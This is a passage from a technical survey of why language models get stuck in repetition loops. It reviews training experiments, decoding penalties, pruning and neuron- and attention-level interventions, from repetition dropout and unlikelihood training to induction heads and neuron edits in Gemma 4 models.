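| 31B, 1.15 | 4 | 9 | 17 | 18 |

The penalty doubled the number of finished answers from the 26B model. In the 31B model it cut exact loops from 24 to 4, but only two more answers finished. Most of the other runs still got stuck, either filling a list with one answer or repeating corrections in different words. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the models lacked some of the facts, such as the titles of television episodes, which a penalty can't supply.

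All of these penalties depend only on which tokens have already appeared, how often and where. They don't take into account what a sentence means, whether the task is finished, or what the text is meant to achieve. So when a penalty ends a loop, changing the token scores was enough to end it, and no aim had to change. An aim could still have influenced the original scores, but this result gives no reason to assume one.

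Stopping a loop with a penalty does not show that the sampler caused the loop. Given the same text, the network still gives the looping token a score of 5.0 and a competing token 4.5, so greedy decoding without the penalty would pick the looping token again. Hollows therefore calls every repetition penalty a workaround for something the model itself gets wrong. Changing the network's scores requires further training or direct edits to its parameters.

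## Training experiments on the causes of loops

Researchers investigate why language models give repeated text such high probabilities by changing how the models are trained and checking whether they then loop more or less. The three possible causes they test are repetition in the training text, the training objective, and a failure to learn the text accurately.

### Repetition in the training text

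A network might repeat itself because it learned from repetitive text. *Repetition In Repetition Out* tested this on GPT-2 networks. Its measure of repetition is the share of *n*-token strings in a text that have already occurred there:

$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-token strings}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-token strings}}$$

For example, "the cat saw the cat" contains four two-word strings, of which three are different, so its rep-2 score is 25%.

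The researchers used five collections of text: Wikipedia articles, web pages, legal documents and two sets of scientific papers. They sorted the texts in each collection from least to most repetitive and divided the sorted list into six parts with equal numbers of words. They trained a separate network on each part, gave all the networks from one collection the same test prompts, and generated text with greedy decoding. Within each collection, networks trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive output. The output was also more than ten times as repetitive as the training text.

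Sorting the texts may have changed more than their repetition. For instance, the most repetitive part of Wikipedia could contain more lists and sports results. The researchers therefore ran another experiment on three of the complete collections, changing only how the network could use repeats. A network draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. During training, they hid repeated strings from this mechanism with a probability of 60%, a method they call repetition dropout. As a control, they hid the same number of tokens chosen at random.

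| Training | Wikipedia | Legal documents | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 51.7% | 74.0% |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.3% | 38.8% | 63.4% |
| Repeated strings hidden | 9.8% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| Human text | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The table shows rep-2 scores under greedy decoding. Hiding repeated strings reduced repetition far more than hiding random tokens did, so less input alone doesn't explain the effect.

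The method also made the networks worse at predicting real text. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 21.98 to 28.26, whereas hiding random tokens raised it only to 23.50. To find out how the network used repeats, the researchers classified 300 repeated word pairs by hand. Almost half served a grammatical purpose, about a quarter belonged to the topic of the text, and about a quarter were stock expressions such as "pair of". Hiding the earlier copy clearly lowered the probability of the topic words but hardly affected the others. Copying therefore helps a network predict names and subject terms, but it can also produce loops.

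Repetition dropout leaves repeated words in the training text. The network is still trained to predict all of them, but often without access to the earlier copy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that learned copying causes loops than that repetitive data itself does.

The amount of repetition in the data also mattered when the researchers further trained LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model. Their datasets included Alpaca, which contains instructions with answers, and one they built from Wikipedia.

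| Further training | Rep-2 of the data | Rep-2 of the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia | 10.3% | 54.1% |

Adding the Wikipedia examples to Alpaca undid most of the improvement, so instruction training alone evidently doesn't prevent repetition. However, these datasets also differ in style and subject, so this comparison isolates the effect of repetition in the training data less well than the one with hidden tokens. In the OPT models, repetition fell sharply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself heavily.

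### A loss that penalises repeats

Ordinary training minimises −log *p*(*x*ₜ), where *p*(*x*ₜ) is the probability the network gives to the actual next token. Welleck and colleagues attribute loops to this objective for two reasons. It rewards good probabilities across the whole vocabulary, but greedy decoding uses only the top token. It also scores one token at a time after human-written text, but a network has to continue its own output when it generates text. In the greedy output they measured, 43% of *n*-token strings were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

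Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(x_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

The set *C*ₜ contains every token that has already appeared in the text, except the correct next one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose α is 1 and the word "rim" has appeared but doesn't come next. If the network gives "rim" a probability of 1%, the penalty is 0.01. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 99% it is 4.6. Training therefore discourages incorrect repeats most strongly when the network gives them a high probability.

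A second version of the method trains the network on its own output. The network greedily continues a 50-token prompt for 100 tokens, and the loss penalises each token that belongs to a repeated string. Welleck and colleagues trained with this version for only 1,500 updates, and about half of those used the original loss.

| Training | Repeated 4-token strings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.64 |
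| Penalty on human text | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Penalty on the network's own text | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

The networks in the first and third rows predict human text about equally well, yet one repeats itself three times as much as the other. Perplexity on ordinary text is therefore a poor predictor of how often a network will loop. This is probably because human text rarely contains the same sentence several times in a row, so ordinary training hardly tests the probabilities a network gives in that situation.

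Crowd workers also preferred the combined method's output, choosing it over that of ordinary training in 82% of comparisons when both networks used beam search. When the ordinary network used nucleus sampling instead, they chose the combined method 59% of the time, a margin that could be due to chance. A smaller group of language researchers preferred the combined method 83% of the time.

These results don't show that the ordinary objective causes loops. That objective reaches its minimum when the network's probabilities match the true ones, so it has no built-in preference for repetition. Unlikelihood training explicitly penalises repeats, so it should reduce them whatever causes loops. *Repetition In Repetition Out* gives a counterexample. Its networks were trained with repeats hidden but with the ordinary objective unchanged, and their share of repeated four-token strings on Wikipedia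 still fell from 32.6% to 2.1%.

### Training on planted loops

DITTO, the method of Xu and colleagues, targets repeated sentences instead of repeated words. It takes a random sentence from the training data and repeats it until the text reaches 1,536 tokens. For each token in the second and later copies, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\bigl(1 - \lvert\, p_n - \lambda\, p_{n-1} \rvert\bigr)$$

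where *p*ₙ is the token's probability in the current copy and *p*ₙ₋₁ its probability in the previous one. Training treats *p*ₙ₋₁ as a fixed number and adjusts only *p*ₙ. With λ = 0.5, the loss is zero if the probability halves with each copy. For a token that had a probability of 0.8 in one copy, the target is 0.4 in the next. If its probability rises to 0.9 instead, the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.69.

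Xu and colleagues trained their network this way for 10,000 steps, mixing the planted loops equally with ordinary text so that the network would still learn to reuse names and set phrases. They compared methods under greedy decoding. One of their measures was MAUVE, which scores how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, from 0 to 1.

| Training | Repeated 4-token strings | Repeated sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
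|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, both versions | 7.6% | 0.05% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.33 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

Unlikelihood training removed more repetition, but Xu and colleagues report that its text often had little to do with the prompt. Human judges preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons. DITTO was also the only method tested that improved perplexity.

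Self-reinforcement and the amount of repetition were partly separate. In networks trained with unlikelihood, the probability of a planted sentence still rose with every copy, even though these networks repeated themselves much less when generating text freely, probably because they started fewer loops. DITTO reversed the rise, but 22% of the four-token strings in its output were still repeats. Most of these must come from repeated phrases, which DITTO doesn't train against, rather than whole sentences.

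DITTO reduced repetition much less in a later test. *Repetition In Repetition Out* applied it to a GPT-2 network trained on the same Wikipedia data, and the share of repeated four-token strings fell from 32.6% to 28.3%. The two studies used different networks, prompts and output lengths, any of which could explain the difference.

### Do models loop because they never train on their own output?

In ordinary training, a network only continues text that people wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own text, which may contain mistakes unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If exposure bias causes loops, a small early mistake should leave the network continuing text unlike its training data, which makes its predictions worse.

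Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, looked for signs of exposure bias in GPT-2. They had it continue web documents from the first 50 tokens. Under greedy decoding, about 93% of the outputs ended up in a loop, compared with under 1% for each sampling method they tried. They reasoned that if exposure bias is responsible, the text must already contain mistakes before the loop starts, and those mistakes must be large enough to put the network in a state it never reached in training.

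To check for mistakes, the researchers compared 50 generated passages, cut off before the loop, with the real continuations. They correctly identified the generated text 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To check the network's state, they took the list of numbers that a middle layer computes for each token and counted how many lists from real text were close to it. About ten tokens before the first repeat, the generated text had fewer of these neighbours than the real continuation. Shuffled text also had few neighbours, which suggests that the count detects unnatural text. However, the count gave stable results only for the largest of the distances they tried.

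When Chiang and Chen compared the generated text with GPT-2's training documents, they unexpectedly found that the number of neighbours rose sharply just before the loop and fell again afterwards. They suggest that the network processed the odd text as if it had appeared in training.

The wording of a loop also matters, because the phrases that GPT-2 loops on are easier to repeat, even after one copy. Chiang and Chen took phrases from GPT-2's loops, placed each one after five sentences of an unrelated article, and measured how closely the network's continuation matched the phrase, on a scale from 0 to 1. After one copy, phrases from loops scored 0.45 and the opening sentences of ordinary articles scored 0.15. After three copies, the scores were 0.89 and 0.49.

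Chiang and Chen conclude that exposure bias is probably part of the cause. Their evidence is consistent with this conclusion but can't establish it, because they trained no networks and so never varied the training data. Even a perfect network would produce unusual text under greedy decoding, just as a run of 100 heads is unusual even for a coin biased toward heads. Greedy decoding, rather than a gap in training, may therefore cause the unfamiliar states.

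Pipis and colleagues offer more direct evidence that flawed text can make a good model loop. They had QwQ-32B greedily continue OpenThinker3-1.5B's attempt at the problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. When they cut the attempt off at its first contradiction, QwQ-32B found the mistake and solved the problem in all five runs. When they cut it off much later, after the smaller model had repeated itself several times, QwQ-32B looped in all five. The network and the sampler were the same in both cases, so the earlier text caused the difference. But the final loop had already begun by the later cut, so self-reinforcement could account for the result without exposure bias.

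To test whether loops arise because models aren't trained on their own output, an experiment would need to train two copies of a model, one of them on its own output, without penalising repetition in either. Sequence-level unlikelihood training comes close, since it trains the model on its own output and works better than the token-level version, which uses only human text. But it also penalises repetition, so it doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of training on the model's own output.

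### Students that loop more than their teacher

The third possible cause is that networks learn their training text inaccurately. Researchers can test this with distillation, in which a smaller "student" network trains on text generated by a larger "teacher". A student that learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher.

Pipis and colleagues found that student models loop far more often than their teachers. They collected 20 answers per problem to the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025. Under greedy decoding, QwQ-32B looped in 4% of its answers, while its students OpenThinker3-7B and OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 10% and 30%. Among three students of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the smaller ones also looped more often, at 76% with 1.5 billion parameters, 49% with 7 billion and 37% with 32 billion. Tests on graduate-level science questions showed the same pattern.

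The text the teacher wrote can't fully explain the loops, since the students trained on it loop more than the teacher does. But the students are also smaller and started from different networks, so the comparison doesn't show which part of their learning went wrong. Some additional reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, made little difference in the one model family where Pipis and colleagues could check. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of answers, and a version with this extra training looped in 45%.

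Models looped more often on hard problems than on easy ones. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by how often a model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest under greedy decoding. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. This fits the idea that models loop where they have learned least, although hard problems may also need longer answers, which give a loop more chances to start.

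The Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated sentences about presenting it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." They find the answer more often when the problem is easy, so they have more chances to loop this way. Difficulty in solving the problem therefore can't be the only cause of loops in reasoning models.

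In one problem, twelve letters form six two-letter words, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, kept restating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut its answer off just before the final loop, sampled 50 continuations from both the student and its teacher at a temperature of 0.7, and used GPT-5 to check whether they contained any of the key insights. 34 of the teacher's continuations did, but only 1 of the student's. At a temperature of 1, the counts were 32 and 8. The student could still produce the right idea, but gave it far too little probability.

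### When the right step is hard to learn

It is hard to list all the possible next steps in a real chain of reasoning, let alone their correct probabilities. Pipis and colleagues therefore built an artificial task in which both are known, adapting a puzzle that Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan introduced in 2024. Pipis and colleagues later found that a technical error had affected their small networks and retrained them, and the results here are the corrected ones.

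The puzzle is a graph, a set of numbered points joined by one-way links. A start point leads to a central point called the root, and five separate paths lead out from the root, one of which ends at the goal. The network receives the numbers of the start and the goal and a shuffled list of the links, and has to write a route from the start to the goal. Every point except the root has only one way forward. At the root, the network has to work out which of the five links leads to the goal, which requires tracing a whole path through the shuffled list.

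The training examples imitate reasoning that sometimes backtracks. At each point, the route moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. A network that learned these probabilities exactly would never loop under greedy decoding, because moving forward is always more likely than jumping back.

Suppose the network cannot predict which of the five links is correct. Together the links have a probability of 0.7, so its best prediction is 0.14 for each. Jumping back to the start is easy to learn and keeps its probability of 0.3, so greedy decoding jumps back every time it reaches the root. At the start, moving forward has a probability of 0.7, so greedy decoding returns to the root and repeats the loop forever.

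Proposition 3.1 of the paper states this in general form. Suppose there are *n* equally common situations. In situation *i*, the training text contains the correct action *a*ᵢ with probability 1 − *p* and an easy action *a*₀ with probability *p*. If a learner can't distinguish the situations, it has to give the same probabilities *q*₀, *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ in all of them. Its average loss is

$$\ell = -p\log q_0 \;-\; \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

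To minimise this while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1, the ratio of each term's weight to its probability has to be the same for all actions:

$$\frac{p}{q_0} = \frac{(1-p)/n}{q_i} = \mu$$

The weights add up to 1 and so do the probabilities, so μ must be 1. This gives

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

Greedy decoding therefore picks the easy action whenever *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.3, three indistinguishable options (*n* = 3) are enough, since each has a probability of only about 0.23. If the easy action leads back to an earlier point, the output loops.

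Pipis and colleagues call this effect risk aversion, though the proof involves no attitude to risk. The learner has to divide the probability of the correct action among several candidates but doesn't have to divide that of the easy action, so the easy action ends up more likely than any single candidate.

The argument predicts an endless loop for an idealised learner that uses only its current position. A real network also processes the route so far, so it could in principle detect the repetition. To test whether this helps, Pipis and colleagues trained a network with about 85 million parameters on two million examples. Under greedy decoding, it mostly alternated between the start and the root. Some routes eventually left this loop, but only 5.48% reached the goal within the length limit, compared with a 20% success rate for picking one path at random.

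Shortening the paths from four steps to two made the correct link much easier to find, and the same kind of network then solved nearly every puzzle without looping. The jumps back to the start, the training objective and the sampler were the same in both versions, so the difficulty of the choice at the root caused the loops in this task.

The choice can also be hard because the network is too small. In another test with the short paths, a network with twelve layers never jumped back from the root under greedy decoding, one with two layers did so about 10 times per puzzle, and one with a single layer did so about 53 times. This may explain why small reasoning models loop more than large ones from the same family. The smaller networks also overestimated the probability of the easy action, jumping back. The single-layer network gave it an average probability of about 0.75 across its visits to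 the root, instead of 0.3.

### What a higher temperature can't repair

Raising the temperature shortened the loops, but the network still hadn't learned the correct link. Pipis and colleagues added some exploration to the training routes so that the network might find the goal by trial and error. At the root, these routes took the correct link with probability 0.5, took one of the four wrong links with total probability 0.2, and jumped back with probability 0.3.

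At a temperature of 1, the network trained on these routes needed 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal within the length limit in about 72% of puzzles, while a perfect learner would almost always reach it. Raising the temperature is therefore a partial fix, because the network can leave the loop but then wanders, since its probabilities are still wrong. Similarly, among real models, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped at high temperatures but still wrote longer answers than their teacher.

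### Errors that persist over time

Loops can also arise when there is nothing hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues changed the training routes so that each followed a randomly selected one of the five paths to its end and returned to the start if it was the wrong one. The correct probability of each path at the root is then 0.2, and the network came close, with errors of around 0.05.

Small errors matter under greedy decoding because the network always takes a path with probability 0.22 over one with 0.19. Its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the root, whereas errors that changed at random between visits would soon have led it to a different path. It took its most-used path about 12 times per puzzle on average and reached the goal in 44% of cases. At temperatures above zero, it succeeded about 99% of the time.

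Self-reinforcement could explain why the top choice stays the same, since each visit adds another copy of that path to the text. But the second choice, which greedy decoding never picks, also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, so the network's errors must be partly stable even without self-reinforcement. Pipis and colleagues compare this with OpenThinker3-1.5B's recurring mistake in the divisibility problem.

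The paper attributes this looping to learning errors, but the sampler also causes much of it. Even a perfect learner, which assigns each path a probability of exactly 0.2, could loop under greedy decoding if the program breaks ties by a fixed rule, because it would choose the same path on every visit. At a temperature of 1, the trained network needed 29.6 steps and a perfect learner 29.9, so a higher temperature fixes nearly all of the problem here.

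Better training examples also solved the problem. In one version, the training routes were more likely to take untried paths. After one path failed, for instance, its probability dropped from 0.2 to 0.1, and that of each of the other four rose to 0.225. The network trained on these routes reached the goal every time under greedy decoding and never took the same path twice. Teachers' reasoning could therefore be better training material if it showed a new approach after each failure.

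The two effects can also combine. Suppose there are ten paths, and the training routes take the correct one with probability 0.5 and four of the wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. After a failed attempt, the network can identify the path it just tried but still can't distinguish between the other nine. It gives the failed path its true probability of 0.125 and divides the remaining 0.875 equally among the other nine, at about 0.097 each. The failed path is then the most probable single choice. A network trained on such routes solved 15% of the puzzles under greedy decoding and 80% at a temperature of 1.

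### How a few looping examples create self-reinforcement

In the experiments with a hard choice at the root, the probability of jumping back didn't grow as a loop continued. With exploration in the training routes, it stayed close to 0.3 on every visit. Self-reinforcement is therefore not inevitable in these networks. Pipis and colleagues then added looping examples, so that one training route in 1,000 only went back and forth between the start and the root. On the first visits the network behaved much as before, but as a loop continued, the probability of jumping back rose towards 1.

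The added looping examples made loops longer and more harmful. At a temperature of 0.2, a network trained without exploration jumped back about 6 times per puzzle without these examples and 34 times with them. The examples also cut its success rate from about 20% to 10%.

Bayes' rule predicts this rise, as it does for repeated lines in a log file, so the network's growing confidence is correct given its training data. An ordinary training route goes from the start to the root and back with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, while a looping route always does. Each round trip therefore multiplies the odds that the route is looping by 1/0.21, or about 4.8. An ideal predictor that starts from odds of 1 to 999 would assign jumping back a probability of 30% on the first visit to the root, 60% after four jumps and 96% after six.

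Pipis and colleagues suggest that large models could learn the same thing from a few heavily repetitive sequences in their training text, though they didn't test this. The effect also occurs only if the network already loops. When the training routes favoured untried paths, the network never repeated a path, so adding looping examples changed nothing.

### Loops in pruned models

Pruning removes parts of a trained network so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. It can make a model loop much more while leaving its scores on standard tests almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues pruned a Llama model in two ways, trained it further on Alpaca to restore lost knowledge, and counted the outputs that consisted mostly of repeated strings.

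| Model | Greedy decoding | Nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.6% | 5.9% |
| Narrower layers | 63.1% | 12.4% |
| Fewer layers | 63.7% | 15.4% |

The pruned models also differ from the original in their further training, but this is unlikely to explain the increase, because training on Alpaca reduced repetition in LLaMA2-7B. Removing capacity from a network therefore seems to cause loops, which is consistent with the results from the small networks in the graph task.

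Lee and colleagues suggest two ways in which this could happen. A pruned network may give more probability to tokens that the original model considered very unlikely, and these can lead into a loop. It may also lose good alternatives. Where the original rated several next words about equally, the pruned network may strongly favour one of them, which makes a loop harder to leave. They combine the two risks in a bound:

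$$P(\text{loop}) \le R \cdot \bar\rho^{\,\ell}$$

Here *R* is the probability of entering a loop, ρ̄ is the highest probability of staying in it for one more step, and ℓ is the number of steps before the text counts as a loop. If ℓ is 60, lowering ρ̄ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the second factor from 55% to 5%.

### Training at the point where loops begin

Lee and colleagues had found that replacing two tokens at the start of a loop often prevents it. A program can't do this while the model is writing, because it recognises a loop only after the repetition has begun. Their method RePAIR instead trains the network on those starting points:

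1. The pruned model continues a prompt, and a program keeps the outputs that loop.
2. The program cuts each one off just before the repetition begins.
3. The original, unpruned model continues the shortened text with nucleus sampling.
4. Training raises the probability of the new continuation relative to the looping one.

The loss for each pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\bigl(0,\; m + \ell^{+} - \ell^{-}\bigr)$$

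where ℓ⁺ is the average of −log *p* over the tokens of the good continuation, ℓ⁻ is the same average for the loop, and *m* is a chosen margin. The loss reaches zero when the good continuation is more probable per token by that margin. Unlike a penalty on repeated words, the method also shows the network what to write instead. Antidoom, which the company Liquid AI introduced in 2026, likewise trains on preferences built where loops begin.

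A companion method, FOCUS, changes how the pruned network learns from the original. Ordinary distillation trains it to match all of the original's probabilities. FOCUS gives extra weight to tokens with very high or very low probability in the original, to keep the pruned network from shifting probability towards bad tokens. Lee and colleagues tested both methods on a pruned Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,000 Wikipedia prompts and nucleus sampling.

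| Training after pruning | Looping outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 7.3% | 21.69 |
| With unlikelihood | 5.4% | 21.67 |
| With DITTO | 5.3% | 22.07 |
| With RePAIR | 2.2% | 22.05 |
| FOCUS | 1.7% | 22.32 |
| FOCUS with RePAIR | 0.6% | 23.12 |

RePAIR reduced loops more than the two older training methods did, and about 4,000 pairs gave most of the benefit. To check whether targeting the start of a loop matters, Lee and colleagues also compared RePAIR with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one whole output over another. Without distillation, 9.7% of four-token strings were repeats after ordinary training, 6.5% after direct preference optimisation and 5.5% after RePAIR. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on preferences, and targeting the start of the loop added a little more.

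Reducing loops didn't always improve the text. FOCUS cut the loop rate to about a quarter, but another language model comparing its outputs with those from ordinary distillation preferred each in 40.1% of cases and called the rest ties. Over 90% of the outputs under nucleus sampling had no loop to begin with, so removing the remaining loops could change only a small share of the comparisons.

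## Experiments that alter a model's neurons and attention

Researchers can test whether part of a trained network helps produce a loop by switching that part off while keeping the prompt and the sampler fixed. If the loop stops, but continues when they switch off similar parts chosen at random, that part probably helped produce it. Further training can't show which parts produce a loop because it changes the whole network at once.

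### How copying turns into a loop

Attention, the mechanism that lets a network use earlier tokens, works through many attention heads. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights.

Some of these are induction heads, which copy what followed the current token earlier in the text. *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) illustrates this with the letters "a b c d e c d e c d e". The last letter, "e", appears twice earlier, followed by "c" both times. An induction head attends to those two "c"s, which makes another "c" more likely.

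This skill lets a model reuse an unfamiliar name or pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. According to Doan, Hiraoka and Inui's *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads appear abruptly early in training and that switching them off removes most in-context learning.

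The same skill can sustain a loop when a model writes. Suppose it has written the South Crater sentence once and begins the next sentence with "The South". An induction head finds the earlier "South" and promotes "Crater". Once the sampler picks "Crater", the head finds the earlier "Crater" and promotes "is", and so on to the full stop. The full stop that ends the second copy matches the one that ended the first, which was followed by "The", so the head promotes "The" again as the start of a third copy.

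More copies also give the head more places to copy from. Suppose it gives the token after each match 50 times the weight of any other token, and 200 other tokens come before the repeated 14-token sentence. After *m* copies, the share of its attention that supports another copy is

$$\frac{50m}{50m + 13m + 200}$$

This share is 19% after one copy, 49% after five and 68% after twenty, and it cannot exceed 79%. The measured probabilities of repeated sentences also rise quickly and then level off. The numbers in this example are invented, and in a real network many heads contribute to each prediction. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory that, during a loop, induction heads come to dominate the next-token scores and suppress the other heads' contributions.

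### Neurons that respond to repetition

Each layer of a network also contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the layer's output in proportion to that number.

Hiraoka and Inui searched for neurons that become more active in loops. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each neuron *n*, they compared the average activation over the 30 tokens before the second copy began with the average over the next 30:

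$$\Delta_n = \bar a_n^{\,\text{loop}} - \bar a_n^{\,\text{before}}$$

A few neurons had a very large difference, and the activations of the top ones kept rising as the loop continued. The last layer had the most of these "repetition neurons", and the middle layers had a smaller group.

To test whether repetition neurons help cause loops or only respond to them, Hiraoka and Inui took 100 new looping texts per model and set these neurons to zero from the point where the repetition began. This removed the repetition from up to 25% of the texts, more than switching off random neurons did. They also raised the same neurons' activations in texts that didn't loop, and many began to repeat. Raising the activations of random neurons also caused many loops, so part of this effect may come from disturbing the network.

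In one of these texts, about a kitchen sink drain, the model finished its sentence and then copied sentences from before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons promote copying in general rather than particular words.

Hiraoka and Inui infer that repetition neurons cause roughly 30% of the repetition problem. Switching neurons off can't reliably measure that share. The experiment understates the neurons' role if other parts of the network take over the copying, and it may overstate their role if the intervention damages the network more generally.

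Doan and colleagues examined whether removing loops harms in-context learning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples and asked it to classify a new string by whether it followed a pattern, such as "XHXH". They switched off either 250 repetition neurons at one depth or the 3% of attention heads that behaved most like induction heads. The table shows how many percentage points the model lost or gained in recognising patterned strings across five tasks.

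| Part switched off | Change in patterns recognised |
|---|---|
| 250 neurons, early layers | −1.7 to +0.5 |
| 250 neurons, middle layers | −7.0 to −1.5 |
| 250 neurons, late layers | −68.0 to −38.0 |
| 3% of heads (induction heads) | −77.1 to −53.1 |

Switching off the late neurons and the induction heads together reduced performance by more than 90% in three of the five tasks. The altered model also got better at recognizing strings without a pattern, so it seems to have answered "no pattern" to nearly everything.

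All these parts also affected loops. In 100 looping texts, switching off the late neurons reduced repetition by up to 40%, and switching off the induction heads reduced it sharply. But switching off random heads also reduced it somewhat, and switching off more than 3% of the induction heads brought some of the repetition back. Switching off the middle neurons was the best compromise, because it reduced repetition without harming in-context learning much. In translation into English, it changed BLEU scores by less than one point, while switching off the late neurons lowered them by 3.6 to 12 points.

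These results support the idea that loops and in-context learning share some of the same mechanisms. An edit that disables copying altogether would therefore remove a useful skill along with the loops.

### Boosting and suppressing features

One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers study features instead. A sparse autoencoder, a small extra network, approximates a layer's activations *x* as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at once:

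$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

Here *w*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how active it is, and *b* is a constant. Adding a multiple of *w*ᵢ to the layer's activations boosts the feature, and subtracting one suppresses it.

In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) boosted features one at a time and scored the output from 0 to 1 by how often single words recurred. They labelled a feature a repetition feature if boosting it produced a score of at least 0.4. The table shows scores on list-generation prompts after they changed all the repetition features in one layer.

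| Model and layer | Unchanged | Repetition features boosted | Other features boosted | Repetition features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 22 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 29 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Boosting these features increased repetition, but this is weak evidence because Yao and colleagues had chosen them for that effect. Suppressing the features reduced repetition, which is more informative, but the comparison lacks a control that suppresses the same number of other features. On ordinary factual questions, where the models already repeated little, suppression changed the scores by only a few hundredths.

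Many of the features that turned up repeatedly concerned names, times and mathematics. Boosting a feature for names could fill a text with names and so raise a score that counts recurring words, even if the feature plays no role in the loops that models produce without intervention.

### Different heads in the same loop

Two loops made of the same words can come from different attention heads. Mahaut and Franzon compared their natural loops, which followed ordinary sentences, with the identical planted ones. For each head in Pythia-1.4B, they estimated how strongly its output favoured the next token of the loop over the most likely token that would end it.

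Two heads promoted both kinds of loop, and their contribution to the natural loops jumped once the repeated text had appeared twice. Another head strongly promoted only the natural loops, and a fourth strongly promoted only the planted ones. In the planted loops, a few heads contributed most to the repetition, while some others increasingly counteracted it. In the natural loops, many heads each contributed a little, and none strongly counteracted the repetition.

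Mahaut and Franzon suggest that many small contributions start a natural loop, which then triggers the copying heads. They measured these contributions without switching any head off, so the proposed sequence still needs a causal test. The distinction may depend on model size, since the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, relied on the same two heads in both cases.

### Editing neurons in Gemma 4

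Lazaridis and colleagues permanently changed the weights of the four Gemma 4 models to stop their loops on long factual lists. They chose the edits using eight list prompts, each run with eight random seeds, both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 128 runs per model. The smallest model, E2B, looped in 13 runs, 12 of them on the prompt about constellations.

The first step was to look for the layers that produced the repeated word. In one E2B loop, the next token was "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", with a probability of 99.997%. Switching off the neurons in layer 13 or 15, or the attention in layer 14, reduced that probability below 2%.

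They then ranked the neurons within a layer by the score

$$\Delta_n = -\sum_{t} a_n(t)\,\frac{\partial \log p(\text{loop token})}{\partial a_n(t)}$$

where *a*ₙ(*t*) is the neuron's activation at position *t*. The derivative measures how sensitive the loop token's probability is to that activation, so the score estimates what would happen if they removed the neuron. A negative score marks a neuron that supports the loop. Since this is only an estimate, they tested the top candidates by generating complete answers.

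The most effective edit changed one neuron in layer 10, which is not where "Scor" got its probability. Removing that neuron barely affected the probability of "Scor" at any single position. Lazaridis and colleagues attribute the edit's success to a small effect that builds up over hundreds of tokens. Removing loop-supporting neurons in layer 15 was worse than doing nothing, because the model settled on a different constellation.

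Setting the three strongest layer-10 neurons to zero still left 4 loops in 128 runs. Reversing the sign of one neuron's output, so that it counteracted repetition, removed all 13 loops.

The one-neuron edit worked much less well on new runs. With new seeds and six prompts not used to select it, loops fell only from 6 to 4 in 96 runs. The edit prevented five loops but caused three new ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 81 answers finished with the edit, compared with 90 without it. The edit was chosen from many neurons and several operations, so it could have fit the original 128 runs particularly well without preventing loops in general.

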